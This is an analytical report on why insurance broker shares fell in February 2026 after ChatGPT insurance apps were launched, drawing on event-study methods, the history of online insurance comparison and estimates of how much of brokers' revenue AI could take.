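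Insurify's founders had not expected the market's reaction. In Insurance Journal's *Insurify’s Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026), Snejina Zacharia, the chief executive, called the news "a tiny announcement" and the reaction exaggerated. She knew how little the app could do but had no special knowledge of why investors sold.

### Tuio's announcement

Others blamed Tuio's app. Alpert opened his article for Barron's with it and mentioned Insurify's only in passing. *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*, Towfighi's report for CNN, also named Tuio as the trigger and credited the explanation to the bank UBS. Both journalists quoted the same UBS analyst, Brian Meredith, so their reports may reflect only his opinion.

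Tuio's announcement gave shareholders in Marsh or Aon more reason to worry than Insurify's, which was about drivers. In the passages Wells quotes, Tuio predicted that customers would be able to get quotes for any kind of insurance, including commercial cover, in an AI conversation, and would soon be able to buy it there. It also suggested that businesses could send AI agents to find their cover. It listed "different layers of intermediaries", a term that covers brokers, among the obstacles that AI was removing.

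The app was no threat to American brokers, because people in the United States could not use it. Alpert wrote that it would sell his readers a policy within the chat, so they would have thought it more advanced than it was. Neither Hughes nor Ross mentioned Tuio, so many investors may not have heard of it on Monday. If the announcement did move prices, the company's predictions about commercial insurance were probably the reason, since so few of the brokers' clients could have used the product.

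Divine treats the two announcements as a "double whammy", and the evidence does not support anything more precise.

### Anthropic's tools and the other falls in February

Investors were nervous about AI before either company published anything. In January, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and on 30 January it released plug-ins that adapted it to particular professions. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reported that investors then sold shares in business software companies because they feared such tools would make the companies' products obsolete. *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* (ITPro) reported that software companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion in market value over six days of falls.

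Shares in companies that sell professional information also fell. Thomson Reuters, which provides research services to lawyers, lost 18% on 3 February, the day Insurify's app went live. Its rivals RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell by double-digit percentages. By Friday 6 February Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which gave investors another reason to worry over the weekend.

The brokers were next, and several other industries followed within days. The figures for 10 to 12 February in the table are Towfighi's.

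| Date | Trigger | Falls in a single day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's plug-ins for Claude Cowork | Thomson Reuters 18% |
| 9 February | Insurify's and Tuio's ChatGPT apps | Six large insurance brokers, 7% to 12% |
| 10 February | A tax-planning feature from Altruist, a start-up serving financial advisers | LPL Financial 8.8%, Raymond James 8.3%, Charles Schwab 7.4% |
| 11 February | No particular product | Property services firms: Cushman & Wakefield 13.8%, Jones Lang LaSalle 12.5%, CBRE 12.2% |
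| 12 February | Claims by Algorhythm Holdings about its freight software | RXO 20.5%, C.H. Robinson 14.5% |

The property firms fell again on 12 February, by 7.6% to 11.5%. The S&P 500 lost 1.6% that day as investors sold companies they expected to lose out to AI, according to Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). Later that month, IBM had its steepest one-day fall since 2000 after Anthropic said AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. At the end of February, a gloomy research memo was enough to push down the S&P 500, according to Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns*.

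This sequence is the best evidence that a general fear of AI made the brokers' fall so large. The triggers were often trivial. Algorhythm, which used to sell karaoke machines, had less than $2 million in quarterly revenue, according to *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026). A Deutsche Bank strategist put Algorhythm's market value at $6 million. Investors reacted to its claims by selling shares in RXO, a much larger freight company, which lost a fifth of its value.

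The property firms' shares fell without a new product to explain it. Jade Rahmani, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told clients that investors were scrutinizing "high-fee, labor-intensive business models" that AI might disrupt. Insurance broking fits that description as well as property services does. Emmanuel Cau of Barclays said investors were in a "sell first think later" mood, and *An AI Minefield* (Sosnick, 2026) described the falls in software, insurance broking and wealth management as overreactions in a market driven by momentum. In such a market, a large fall is weak evidence that the news behind it was important.

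Still, fear of Anthropic's tools had not been enough to bring down the brokers' shares in the first week of February. WTW's shares rose that week, while Thomson Reuters had one of its worst days in years. The brokers' shares fell together only on the morning two companies announced insurance apps. The falls in other companies' shares later in the month are also weaker evidence against the app's role than they appear, because the brokers' losses on Monday may have encouraged investors to look for other businesses that AI could hurt.

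### Were the brokers' businesses already weakening?

The brokers had been out of favour with investors for more than a year. In the first ten months of 2025, MarshBerry's index of six brokers fell by 10.2%, while the S&P 500 rose by 12.3%. Commercial insurance was getting cheaper, especially for property, which held down brokers' commissions.

The decline continued in early 2026. Alpert wrote on 11 February that the sector had lost more than 15% since the start of the year, but his figure includes Monday's fall. MarshBerry's index lost 8.9% that day, so if Alpert's figure runs to Monday's close, the sector had fallen roughly 7% before the announcements.

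The brokers' results for the last quarter of 2025 were mixed. MarshBerry's *Q4 2025 Earnings Wrap-up* reports that Brown & Brown's organic growth dropped from 3.5% to −2.8%, partly because the company had earned unusual claims revenue a year earlier. Its revenue of $1.61 billion also fell short of the $1.65 billion analysts expected. In the excess and surplus market, property rates generally fell by 15 to 30%. Organic growth at Ryan Specialty, which depends on that market, fell from 15% to 6.6%. The company's founder, Patrick Ryan, said he had not seen sentiment in the insurance market change so quickly in more than 60 years.

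None of this explains a sudden fall on 9 February. The brokers' index lagged the S&P 500 by 22.5 percentage points over about 210 trading days in 2025, or roughly a tenth of a point per day. On 9 February alone it lagged by 9.4 points. Hughes, Ross and Reuters, in their accounts of the fall, didn't mention any broker publishing shocking results that morning. Such results could have made investors react suddenly to slowly weakening growth, but one company's figures would be unlikely to send all six brokers down by 7% or more.

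The table compares each broker's results with the fall in its share price. It also shows the percentage of revenue from consulting and similar services, because Palazola thought this work was most at risk from the new AI tools.

| Broker | Organic growth, third quarter 2025 | Organic growth, fourth quarter 2025 | Consulting and other services, share of 2025 revenue | Fall on 9 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
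| WTW | 5% | 6% | At least 46% | 12.1% |
| Gallagher | 4.8% | 5% | 13%, chiefly claims handling | 9.8% |
| Aon | 7% | 5% | 34% | 9.3% |
| Ryan Specialty | 15% | 6.6% | No separate figure | 7.9% |
| Marsh | 4% | 4% | 36% | 7.5% |
| Brown & Brown | 3.5% | −2.8% | No separate figure | 6.9% |

Apart from Ryan Specialty, the brokers with the strongest growth saw their shares fall furthest. WTW's growth had improved, and its revenue of $2.94 billion had beaten analysts' expectations by $80 million, yet its shares fell most. Brown & Brown had the worst quarter, but its shares fell least. They were already far below their 12-month high, so investors had probably reacted to its problems earlier. WTW's shares were still close to their 12-month high and had more room to fall.

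Intelligent Insurer's *Broker stocks punished by AI fears* (2026) reported on 17 February that an equity brokerage had made a similar complaint, arguing that investors had given the insurance brokers no credit for stable growth in the fourth quarter.

Consulting does not explain the ranking much better. WTW depends on it most and fell most, as Palazola's remark would suggest. But Marsh fell less than Aon despite earning slightly more of its revenue from consulting, and Gallagher, which does very little consulting, fell more than either. With only six companies, any pattern could also be a coincidence.

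### What an event study can and cannot show

Economists usually test explanations like these with an event study. It compares a share's actual return on the day of the news with the return that the market's movement would predict. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta measures how far a share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is the return the share usually earns on a day when the market stays flat. Researchers estimate both from ordinary trading before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper about which companies qualify for certain stock indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. For an event on 9 February 2026, that period would run from early February to late December 2025. Anthropic's plug-ins had not yet appeared, so the February 2026 panic could not distort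 the estimates.

Suppose that WTW's alpha was zero and its beta 0.6. The S&P 500 rose by 0.5% on 9 February, so WTW's shares should have risen by 0.3%. They fell by 12.1%:

−12.1% − (0 + 0.6 × 0.5%) = −12.4%

The choice of beta hardly matters because the market moved so little. A beta of 0.2 gives an abnormal return of −12.2%, and a beta of 1 gives −12.6%.

Researchers then check whether the result could be chance. If WTW's shares normally moved by about 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a fall of 12.4% would be about eight times the usual size. That would rule out chance and show that something specific to WTW, or to brokers in general, happened between Friday's close and Monday's.

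MarshBerry's index of brokers fell by 8.9%, only 3.2 percentage points less than WTW. About three quarters of WTW's fall was therefore common to brokers, which suggests that the cause was news about the whole industry. The gap between WTW and its rivals was somewhat wider than 3.2 points, because the index includes WTW itself.

The method cannot divide the fall between Insurify and Tuio, because it produces one number for the day that combines the effects of both announcements and any other news about brokers. The result would be the same if Insurify accounted for 10 of WTW's 12.4 points and Tuio for 2.4, or the reverse. Minute-by-minute prices would not help much either. Insurify published before the market opened, so the first trade of the day already reflected its news, along with whatever else investors had read by then.

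There may be no correct way to divide the fall between the announcement and the fear already in the market. An announcement that would have attracted little attention in a calm month might cause heavy selling a week after Anthropic's tools had set off a fall in software shares. In that case the fear and the announcement were both necessary, and no number of points can be assigned to either alone.

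### What research on other AI launches has found

Studying many launches at once reduces this problem, because unrelated news on any one date tends to cancel out. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) did this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use. Around releases by the leading AI companies, the shares that moved most closely with AI use beat those at the other end of the scale by 1.7% over five days. After adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, the gap shrank to 0.9%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

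Borri and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang. It found that after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, shares in companies whose employees did more work that AI could help with or take over outperformed shares in companies whose employees did less by about 5%. Investors seem to have expected AI to make such companies more profitable. In February 2026, they sold shares in companies with similar kinds of work, so news that AI can do a job does not by itself determine whether the employer's shares will rise or fall.

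Taboga compared the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% around each release, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek's release because investors thought cheaper AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3's release, rival Chinese developers fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%.

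Taboga used these differences to infer what investors had learned from each launch, but declined to say how much of any fall the launches caused. Companies were publishing results during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares as the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Such news could have either reduced or increased the measured effect, so Taboga did not treat the falls even as upper limits on what the launches caused. The app's effect on broker shares is easier to isolate in one respect, because the wider market was calm on 9 February.

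*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examined how shares reacted to Anthropic's news from the same months. Its sample of 31 companies included eight that earn money from maintaining or replacing old computer systems, 16 financial companies likely to depend on such systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies for comparison. It added up each company's abnormal returns over three trading days around 24 February, when the news about COBOL was spreading. The total averaged −6.4% for the eight service companies, which included IBM, and −2.6% for the financial companies.

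In Gong's event study, the service companies lost only 0.9% over 24 and 25 February. Almost all of their fall must therefore have come on 23 February, the day CNBC covered the story.

Gong measured these losses against the comparison group, which included Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit. Those three had fallen by between 25% and 40% from the start of the year to mid-February, according to Reuters. The study therefore shows how much worse the service companies did than other companies that AI was thought to threaten, and it may understate their total losses from AI.

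Gong then tested whether a company's line of business could explain the size of its fall. Service companies did 2.6 percentage points worse after allowing for the other factors, a borderline statistically significant result. The model explained only about a sixth of the variation among the 31 companies. The same test for 9 February would need each broker's revenue from car and home insurance, which the large brokers do not publish, and would include far fewer companies.

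## Why had online comparison not already displaced US insurance agents?

People had predicted the end of insurance brokers and agents before. Meyer Shields, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told Divine that "apocalyptic" scenarios had come up often in his about 30 years in the industry, and that people made the same argument when the internet arrived. Online comparison pushed some prices down, and British drivers now use it heavily. In the United States, Google tried to build a comparison service without the biggest car insurers and gave up after a year. Even in Britain, most customers renew with their existing insurer, and brokers still sell about a third of personal lines.

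### Life insurance in the 1990s

*Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002) measured how the first comparison sites affected the price of term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set number of years. By 1996, customers could enter their age, sex and answers to medical questions on several American sites and see quotes from many insurers within seconds.

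The two economists could check their results against the history of these sites. Internet use had been growing for years before most of the sites opened in 1996. The sites also left out whole life policies, which last until death and build up savings. If the sites were pushing prices down, the effect should have appeared only from 1996 and only in term policies.

In their October 2000 draft, Brown and Goolsbee used records of almost 11,000 term life policies sold between 1992 and 1997. The records did not show which buyers had been online, so they estimated the likelihood from a separate survey of almost 100,000 people, matching the two groups by characteristics such as age and state. They compared prices per $1,000 of cover, adjusting for the buyer's age, sex, smoking, occupation and state, the size and length of the policy, and interest rates.

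By 1995, term and whole life policies each cost just under 7% less than in 1992. By 1997, the same term policy cost 27% less than in 1992, while whole life prices had held steady or risen slightly since 1995. Term prices fell by 32% in California, Virginia and Washington, where internet use was highest, but by only 13% in Alabama, Louisiana, Kentucky and Arkansas, where it was lowest. Growing internet use had no significant effect on prices before comparison sites existed.

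Brown and Goolsbee concluded that the growth of the internet had cut term life prices by 8 to 15%. Annual premiums on the term policies that Americans bought in 1995 were about $1.44 billion, so the saving was between $115 million and $215 million a year. However, the data did not identify the insurers, and some buyers may have paid less because they chose a worse insurer.

At first, online comparison also widened the gap between what similar people paid. When hardly anyone compares prices, insurers can charge nearly everyone a high price. Once a few people start comparing, some insurers cut prices to win them while others keep charging the rest more. In the study, the gap began to narrow only after about 5% of a group had researched insurance online.

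Comparison sites showed customers a list of prices that only brokers had been able to see before, but customers almost never bought a policy on the sites. They still had to deal with an offline seller, and some policies required a blood test. If the commission rate stayed the same, a seller on commission would have earned 8 to 15% less on each policy but would still have made the sale.

### How comparison works in Britain

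Ross Broadfoot, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, wrote on 10 February that Insurify's app gave Americans their first real chance to find prices they could act on. Britons had been able to do this since their comparison sites began, so he saw the app as a change to the US market rather than a global one.

A British driver gives a comparison site 49 pieces of information about herself and her car, and a home insurance customer gives 61. Peter Duffy, who runs MoneySuperMarket's owner, Mony Group, gave these figures in July 2026 to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, which published his evidence in *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026). MoneySuperMarket searches more than 200 car policies and lists the suitable ones, cheapest first. The driver can compare their terms side by side before she buys from the insurer or broker offering the policy.

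The seller pays the site a fee, usually fixed, only if the customer buys. Compare the Market, another large site, produced 42 million quotes in the year to June 2025 and sold about 10 million policies. Its chief executive, Mark Bailie, said its insurance revenue was about 11% of the premiums. Sites' contracts require an insurer to charge the same price on its own website as on theirs. But Britain's competition authority, the CMA, banned agreements that stop car insurers from selling more cheaply on other online platforms.

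By this standard, Broadfoot was generous to Insurify's app, which showed estimates rather than quotes that a driver could accept. Americans could compare car insurance online well before 2026, on Insurify's website and others. Unlike in the US, almost every large insurer in Britain takes part in online comparison.

The table shows how many British customers use it. The first three rows come from Steve Dukes, who runs the comparison site Confused.com, and the fourth is calculated from his figures. The last row is an estimate by the research firm GlobalData, cited in *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*, which the sites' trade body, the Digital Comparison Association, submitted to the same committee.

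| British customers | Car insurance | Home insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Renew with the same insurer | About 60% | Over 70% |
| Switch to another insurer | About 40% | About 30% |
| Switchers who use comparison, average for both | About 80% | About 80% |
| Share of all policies, calculated | 32% | 24% |
| Share of all purchases, GlobalData | 33.7% | 27.4% |

The two estimates are close. Duffy thought the 80% was probably too low for cars and too high for homes. Adjusting for that would narrow the gap for cars but widen it for homes. The trade body also reports that comparison sites account for about 55 to 60% of new car insurance premiums. That figure excludes renewals, so comparison sites may not sell more than half of all car policies.

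Compare the Market dates from 2004, and more than 20 years later comparison sites have about a third of the British car insurance market. Dukes said their share had grown by only one or two percentage points in the past few years, and Duffy expected little further growth. Bailie told the committee that people who don't switch pay about 20% more. He has an obvious interest in that figure, which he attributed to a study by Imperial. If he is right, most British customers are missing a substantial saving that he estimates would take them ten minutes to find.

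### What became of British brokers

British brokers kept their share of the market but lost much of their margin and many of their branches. At the ten largest insurers, brokers sold 32% of new car policies in 2011/12, comparison sites sold 21%, and the insurers' own websites and phone lines sold 38%, according to the Competition Commission's *Background to private motor insurance (insurers, brokers and price comparison websites)* (2013).

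The commission also cited an estimate that brokers had 35% of personal lines in 2010. *UK Personal Lines Insurance Distribution*, a GlobalData report, put their share at 34.4% in 2023. Graeme Trudgill, chief executive of the British Insurance Brokers' Association, told the Financial Services Regulation Committee in June 2026 that it was about a third. These estimates use different methods, so the small differences mean little, but none suggests that brokers' share collapsed.

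One reason is that brokers joined the comparison sites. Many of the brands listed belong to brokers, and the Competition Commission found that customers were largely unaware whether they were buying from a broker or an insurer. Trudgill said the sites' fees take the vast majority of a broker's commission and leave a very small margin. Insurers' own brands have also been winning on price. Insurance Post's *Brokers lose share as direct insurers tighten grip on aggregator business* reported research in which ten insurers held 72% of the most competitive positions for car insurance and 81% for home insurance.

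The branches fared worse. Swinton, a high-street broker, had 512 branches in Great Britain when the Competition Commission wrote about it. It had 325 when Insurance Age published *Swinton to close 130 branches*, and planned to have 195 by the middle of 2017. It then announced that it would close 84 more and cut 900 jobs. The company told The Independent that 90% of its customers now bought by phone or online. Later cuts left 59, according to Insurance Business' *Swinton branches to drop to less than 60*.

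Swinton is a more worrying precedent for local American insurance agents than brokers' steady market share suggests. A policy sold through a website still counts as a broker's sale, but it doesn't save the jobs of staff when a branch closes. The large brokers whose shares fell on 9 February have more reason to be reassured. Trudgill estimated that about 90% of British commercial insurance still goes through brokers, after two decades of car insurance being sold online.

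### Google Compare

Google brought its comparison service to the United States in March 2015, starting with car insurance in California. Its announcement cited a finding that 80% of drivers thought they would find a better policy if they could compare more than two companies (Google, 2015). Google earned referral commissions and in some cases held a licence to sell policies itself.

The service spread slowly. In May a Google manager said it would soon reach Texas, Pennsylvania and Illinois, but it did not reach Illinois, its second state, until November, according to a timeline in Digital Insurance. On 22 February 2016, Google emailed its partners that it would close the service in the United States and Britain on 23 March.

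Google gave more than one reason for closing Google Compare. *Google reverses course with closure of car insurance service* (2016) reported that Google told insurers and lenders the service had attracted less traffic than it expected. But ITIJ's *Google to close Google Compare in the US and UK* reported that a spokesman said searches remained high and revenue was minimal because few products were available. Both explanations could be true if many people searched Google for insurance but few went on to use the comparison service.

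Google Compare did offer a limited choice. It listed 28 car insurers at the end, but State Farm, Geico, Allstate and Progressive had not taken part, according to *Google to close its car-insurance comparison website, Google Compare* (Yerak, 2016). These insurers already had ways to reach customers; State Farm, for example, sells mainly through its own agents, and Geico mainly sells directly. Joining would have placed their prices next to cheaper ones and made them pay commission on customers they might have won anyway. Without them, a driver who used Google Compare still had to check several of the best-known companies separately.

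Fox Business' *Google Shuttering Comparison-Shopping Site* described further difficulties for Google. It needed approval state by state, and it had to ask shoppers for more information than it did for a flight or a pair of shoes. Insurers also already paid Google for search advertisements, and analysts at Forrester Research had warned that some would resent it for selling policies in competition with them.

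American regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's British service closed on the same day. Google had bought a British comparison company, BeatThatQuote, in 2011 and launched its car insurance service there in September 2012. Three of Britain's four large comparison sites told the Competition Commission they considered Google one of their closest competitors. Google had a huge audience in a country where people were used to comparing insurance, but it still could not make the business worth keeping.

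### The Amazon Insurance Store

Amazon tried offering home insurance in Britain in October 2022. It started with Ageas UK, Co-op and LV= General Insurance and planned to add more insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Pulls Plug on UK Home Insurance Venture* (2024). Coverager's *The Amazon Insurance Store is officially closed* reported that it later added only Policy Expert and Urban Jungle. MoneySuperMarket, by comparison, now offers more than 100 home insurance policies.

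On 24 January 2024, 15 months after the launch, Amazon announced it would close the store. It told Insurance Times (2024) only that it had been reviewing various businesses and had made a "difficult decision". The small choice of insurers probably hurt the store, but Amazon never confirmed this.

Patience seems to matter more than a famous name. Google closed its American comparison service after one year. Bailie told the House of Lords committee that Compare the Market needed 18 years to persuade Aviva to join and 20 years to persuade Direct Line. He must have meant their main brands, because by 2013 both companies were already selling car insurance on comparison sites under other names, such as Quotemehappy and Churchill. This let them compete for customers who compare prices while keeping their best-known brands off those sites.

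### How do Americans buy car and home insurance?

Three decades after the internet arrived, Shields sees only limited success in selling insurance directly to Americans. Direct sales of car insurance have grown, but he counts only Progressive, Geico and Allstate as main companies in that market. He puts the direct share of home insurance at "probably less than 10% — maybe 7% or 8%".

Shields's 8% is an analyst's rough estimate, and he gave no source for it. It counts only direct sales, which involve no agent, so it leaves out policies bought online through an agent such as Insurify. The share of Americans who buy home insurance online could be well above 8% even if Shields is right. Josh Esterov of CreditSights told Ross that car, home and some small business insurance tend to be bought online now. He gave no figures, and if he was including online sales by agents, he and Shields disagree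 less than they seem to.

British data support Shields on one point, since people there also switch home insurance less often than car insurance and use comparison sites for it less. Buying a home policy involves answering more questions, and British buyers often arrange one with their bank because a mortgage requires it. But the British figures count sales through comparison sites, so they cannot confirm a direct share of 7 or 8% in the United States. That share suggests that few American homeowners buy without an agent, but it is not reliable enough for calculating how much business agents could lose.

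Shields read the low figure as a sign that people don't want to buy even simple insurance through technology. It could also reflect a lack of good online services, since insurers that rely on agents have little reason to build ones that compete with them. Evidence from Britain suggests that both explanations are partly right, because online comparison grew there as more insurers joined, but most customers still don't shop around.

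### From a price on a screen to a policy

An American company that quotes insurance prices online needs a licence to sell the policies. Each state licenses the people and firms that sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Most states base their definitions of these terms on a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state regulators. Under that law, selling means exchanging a policy for money on an insurer's behalf. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating includes advising a buyer directly about the terms of a particular policy, if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers.

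A chatbot can explain collision cover and stay well outside these definitions. If it tells a driver in Phoenix to apply to a particular insurer, its owner may be soliciting. OpenAI could leave soliciting to Insurify, which is licensed in all 50 states.

In the ordinary market for car and home insurance, an insurer generally has to file its rates with the state and charge the prices they produce. An AI model can look for the insurer whose rates suit a driver best, but it cannot negotiate a discount. It also needs access to the insurer's own system to get a firm price, and only the insurer can grant that access.

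The insurer then checks the driver's answers against her driving record, past claims and, in most states, information from her credit history. A few states, including California, do not let car insurers use credit history to set prices. A driver who tells a chatbot that her credit is good and forgets a speeding ticket may see a low estimate that rises when the insurer checks.

Insurers are also wary of giving AI companies their data. Trevor Jones, a partner at the advisory firm West Monroe, said in Snape's *AI vs brokers* that he did not expect insurers to let OpenAI or Anthropic use that data freely, especially customer data.

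Responsibility for bad advice is another reason. Trudgill told the House of Lords committee that a British client whose claim fails may well sue the broker, and that every broker carries insurance against such mistakes. British rules also require a seller to find out what the customer needs, propose a policy that fits and give the customer a record of those needs. Comparison sites reduce the risk by presenting information and leaving the choice to the customer. Bailie said this was why his site does not tell people which insurer is better.

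Michael Huttner and Carl Lofthagen, analysts at the bank Berenberg, told clients that OpenAI might not want to take on the regulation and liability that come with selling insurance. They expected AI companies to work with brokers and comparison sites instead, Snape reported.

Duffy also objected that a regulated seller has to be able to show that the same answers produce the same result, and to explain any difference. Language models work on probabilities and may answer the same question differently each time. An app such as Insurify's avoids part of this problem because its prices don't come from the language model, but ChatGPT could still give a driver poor advice about how much cover she needs.

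British comparison sites want regulators to apply the same rules to AI tools as to them. The Digital Comparison Association warned that a customer who buys through an unregulated foreign AI tool would lose the right to take a dispute to Britain's financial ombudsman, probably without realising it. The association's members would benefit from stricter rules for a new competitor, but customers would indeed lose this protection.

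### State laws on AI and the European alternative

Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating insurers' use of AI. Its 2021 law SB 21-169 requires insurers to show that their AI systems do not discriminate unfairly against customers. Divine argues that an app offering quotes in ChatGPT would therefore face stricter requirements in Colorado than in most other states. That is more plausible for an app whose own model sets prices or decides who gets an offer than for one like Insurify's, which draws on prices that insurers have already quoted.

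A working group at the NAIC is developing model rules on AI. Each state decides whether to adopt them, and Divine reports that states have done so unevenly. A company that wants to sell by chat across the country has to follow rules that vary by state.

Tuio, the Spanish company that launched its ChatGPT app on the same day as Insurify's announcement, operates under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive. The directive lets a firm register in its home country and then sell in other member states after notifying the authorities. It also counts a comparison website as an insurance distributor if customers can use it, directly or indirectly, to conclude a contract. In American law, a comparison website's status depends on the definition of soliciting.

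Countries can add stricter rules to the directive's minimum standards, so the European system is not fully uniform. It had also not led to a complete sale in ChatGPT by February 2026. Tuio's app gave Spanish customers personalised but non-binding quotes for home insurance, and they had to leave ChatGPT to buy, as Insurify's customers did. State-by-state rules slow American companies down, but Tuio had got no further than Insurify under the European rules.

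### Which obstacles can AI remove?

Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani built the software behind Tuio's app, told Divine that the internet had not displaced brokers because buyers had to supply complicated personal information and struggled to compare policies written in different ways. He expects AI to remove both difficulties.

He makes a good case on the first point. Someone whose AI model can read her documents may only need to check the 49 answers it fills in, instead of typing them herself. Vullierme said businesses were already doing this with AI tools connected to their accounts, payroll and contracts.

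AI can also help with policy wording, and comparison sites use it themselves. MoneySuperMarket has a tool that answers typed questions about a policy, such as whether its European driving cover extends to Albania. But the sites cannot compare how well insurers pay claims, even with a better model, because insurers don't publish the figures. Bailie said four in ten insurers had agreed to his proposed definitions for reporting claims, one in ten had refused and the rest had not settled on a definition.

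The biggest change could come from customers who never shop around. Vullierme described businesses whose AI agents automatically look for new quotes when a policy comes up for renewal. If households used such agents too, many more would switch. If 60% of British drivers switched each year instead of 40%, and 80% of those switching still used comparison sites, the sites' share of car policies would rise from 32% to 48%. Shields also expects AI to make customers less loyal, but only gradually.

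More comparison shopping would probably lower premiums, as it did for term life insurance, and so reduce the commission on each policy. American agents could therefore lose income even if they kept most of their customers.

The large insurers that stayed out of Google Compare can refuse to take part in chatbot comparisons for the same commercial reasons.

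## How much of the brokers' business could such a tool take?

In March 2026, Arthur J. Gallagher said that about 1% of its revenue came from business more exposed to AI. Two weeks earlier, analysts at Bank of America had warned that insurance brokers and agents could lose 10 to 20% of their business. Small businesses, and how many of them the large brokers serve, probably explain much of the gap.

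### Gallagher's 1%

Gallagher discussed its exposure on 17 March in a conference call it had announced as its regular quarterly meeting with investors (Arthur J. Gallagher, 2026). Tracy Dolin-Benguigui, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Divine that the company had found $500 million of premiums from personal lines and very small businesses, and considered $200 million of that more susceptible to AI. After accounting for commissions, she put this at "something like 1%" of global revenue.

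The sums cannot be premiums if the 1% is right, because a broker keeps only a small part of each premium. According to a machine-edited transcript, *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Quarterly Investor Meeting with Management* (2026), the company's US retail business, including recent acquisitions, earns a little over $4.5 billion on about $35 billion of premiums, or about 13%. Figures for Britain, Australia and New Zealand in MarketBeat's *Arthur J. Gallagher Investor Day* give 16%.

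The table compares both readings with Gallagher's 2025 revenue of $13.9 billion and the $16.55 billion that Klauber and colleagues at William Blair forecast for 2026.

| Reading | Revenue exposed | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million of premiums, of which Gallagher keeps 13% | $26 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $200 million of revenue | $200 million | 1.4% | 1.2% |
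| $500 million of revenue | $500 million | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The $200 million is almost certainly revenue rather than premiums, because Gallagher would have to keep about 70% of that amount in premiums to earn 1% of its 2025 revenue. A summary of the call in Stock Analysis' *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Earnings Call Transcripts* also refers to a small portion of "revenues" at risk, but gives no amount. MarketBeat's account and Quartr's *Arthur J. Gallagher (AJG) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) mention neither sum, so both sums depend on Dolin-Benguigui's description.

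The estimate is plausible because most of Gallagher's clients in the Americas are mid-sized businesses that spend between $100,000 and $2.5 million a year on premiums, far more than a household or a small shop. But Gallagher had an incentive to reassure its shareholders, and it decided which businesses counted as very small and which of their policies AI could threaten. The figure also leaves out consulting, the work that Palazola of Bloomberg thought most at risk.

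Gallagher's 1% also doesn't apply to the other brokers. Brown & Brown sells home and car insurance through local offices, so its share could be higher, while WTW mostly serves large companies and probably has less of this business.

### Bank of America's 10 to 20%

Bank of America's analysts looked at the commissions paid by six insurers that sell to households and small businesses, according to *$15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together these insurers paid independent insurance agents more than $15 billion in 2025, largely for simple policies. Progressive paid over $6 billion, Travelers about $3.35 billion and Hartford about $1.25 billion.

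The analysts thought AI could do a meaningful part of the work of 20,000 to 30,000 independent agents across the United States. Divided among that many agents, $15 billion comes to $500,000 to $750,000 each. Most of it presumably goes to local agencies, not to Marsh or Aon. The total includes some complicated policies and covers only the six insurers, so it is just a rough guide to the commissions at risk.

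The analysts linked these commissions to the listed brokers through acquisitions. Large brokers have bought hundreds of small agencies with small, simple accounts, and publish too little for investors to see how many of these accounts they now own. Gallagher is a good test of this argument. Since the start of 2020, it has bought firms with more than $6 billion of annual revenue, according to MarketBeat. Even if all $500 million of its revenue from personal and very small business accounts came from those firms, it would make up only about 8% of the acquired revenue.

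That share looks low for a collection of local agencies. Either Gallagher bought agencies with an unusually large share of commercial business, or it set the limit for "very small" so low that it left out many ordinary small businesses. Bank of America's analysts would count many of those businesses as exposed. Gallagher knows its own accounts and the analysts do not, so its figure is the better estimate of what a tool like Insurify's could reach today, but it is little help in estimating what a more capable tool could reach later.

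Bank of America also expected AI to affect the business that brokers keep. Its analysts did not expect Coca-Cola to buy its insurance from a chatbot, but a large company that used AI to understand the insurance market better could bargain harder over what it pays. They thought growth at a typical agency business could fall from 3–7% a year to 1–5%. This forecast is somewhat more credible because a bank that hopes to advise companies on deals has little to gain from gloomy research about them.

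### Could AI do a commercial broker's work?

Those who thought investors had overreacted mostly argued that commercial insurance is too complicated for AI. Chen of CreditSights told Ross that mid-sized and large companies have complex risks that often need custom policies, and that she did not think AI could handle these "at this point". Her colleague Esterov said the industry had had "almost no success" selling its more complex products online. He also said AI would only improve, so neither ruled out that this could change in ten years.

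Raphaël Vullierme of WaniWani told Divine that within a decade AI will be able to do everything involved in matching buyers with insurers. In his example, a company's AI agent tells an insurer's AI agent that it represents a pet food distributor in Iowa with $10 million in revenue. The two agents work out a custom offer, and the company approves it. He said this was already possible for every kind of risk, but accepted that complex commercial business was essentially safe for brokers in the short term because risk managers want to deal with people.

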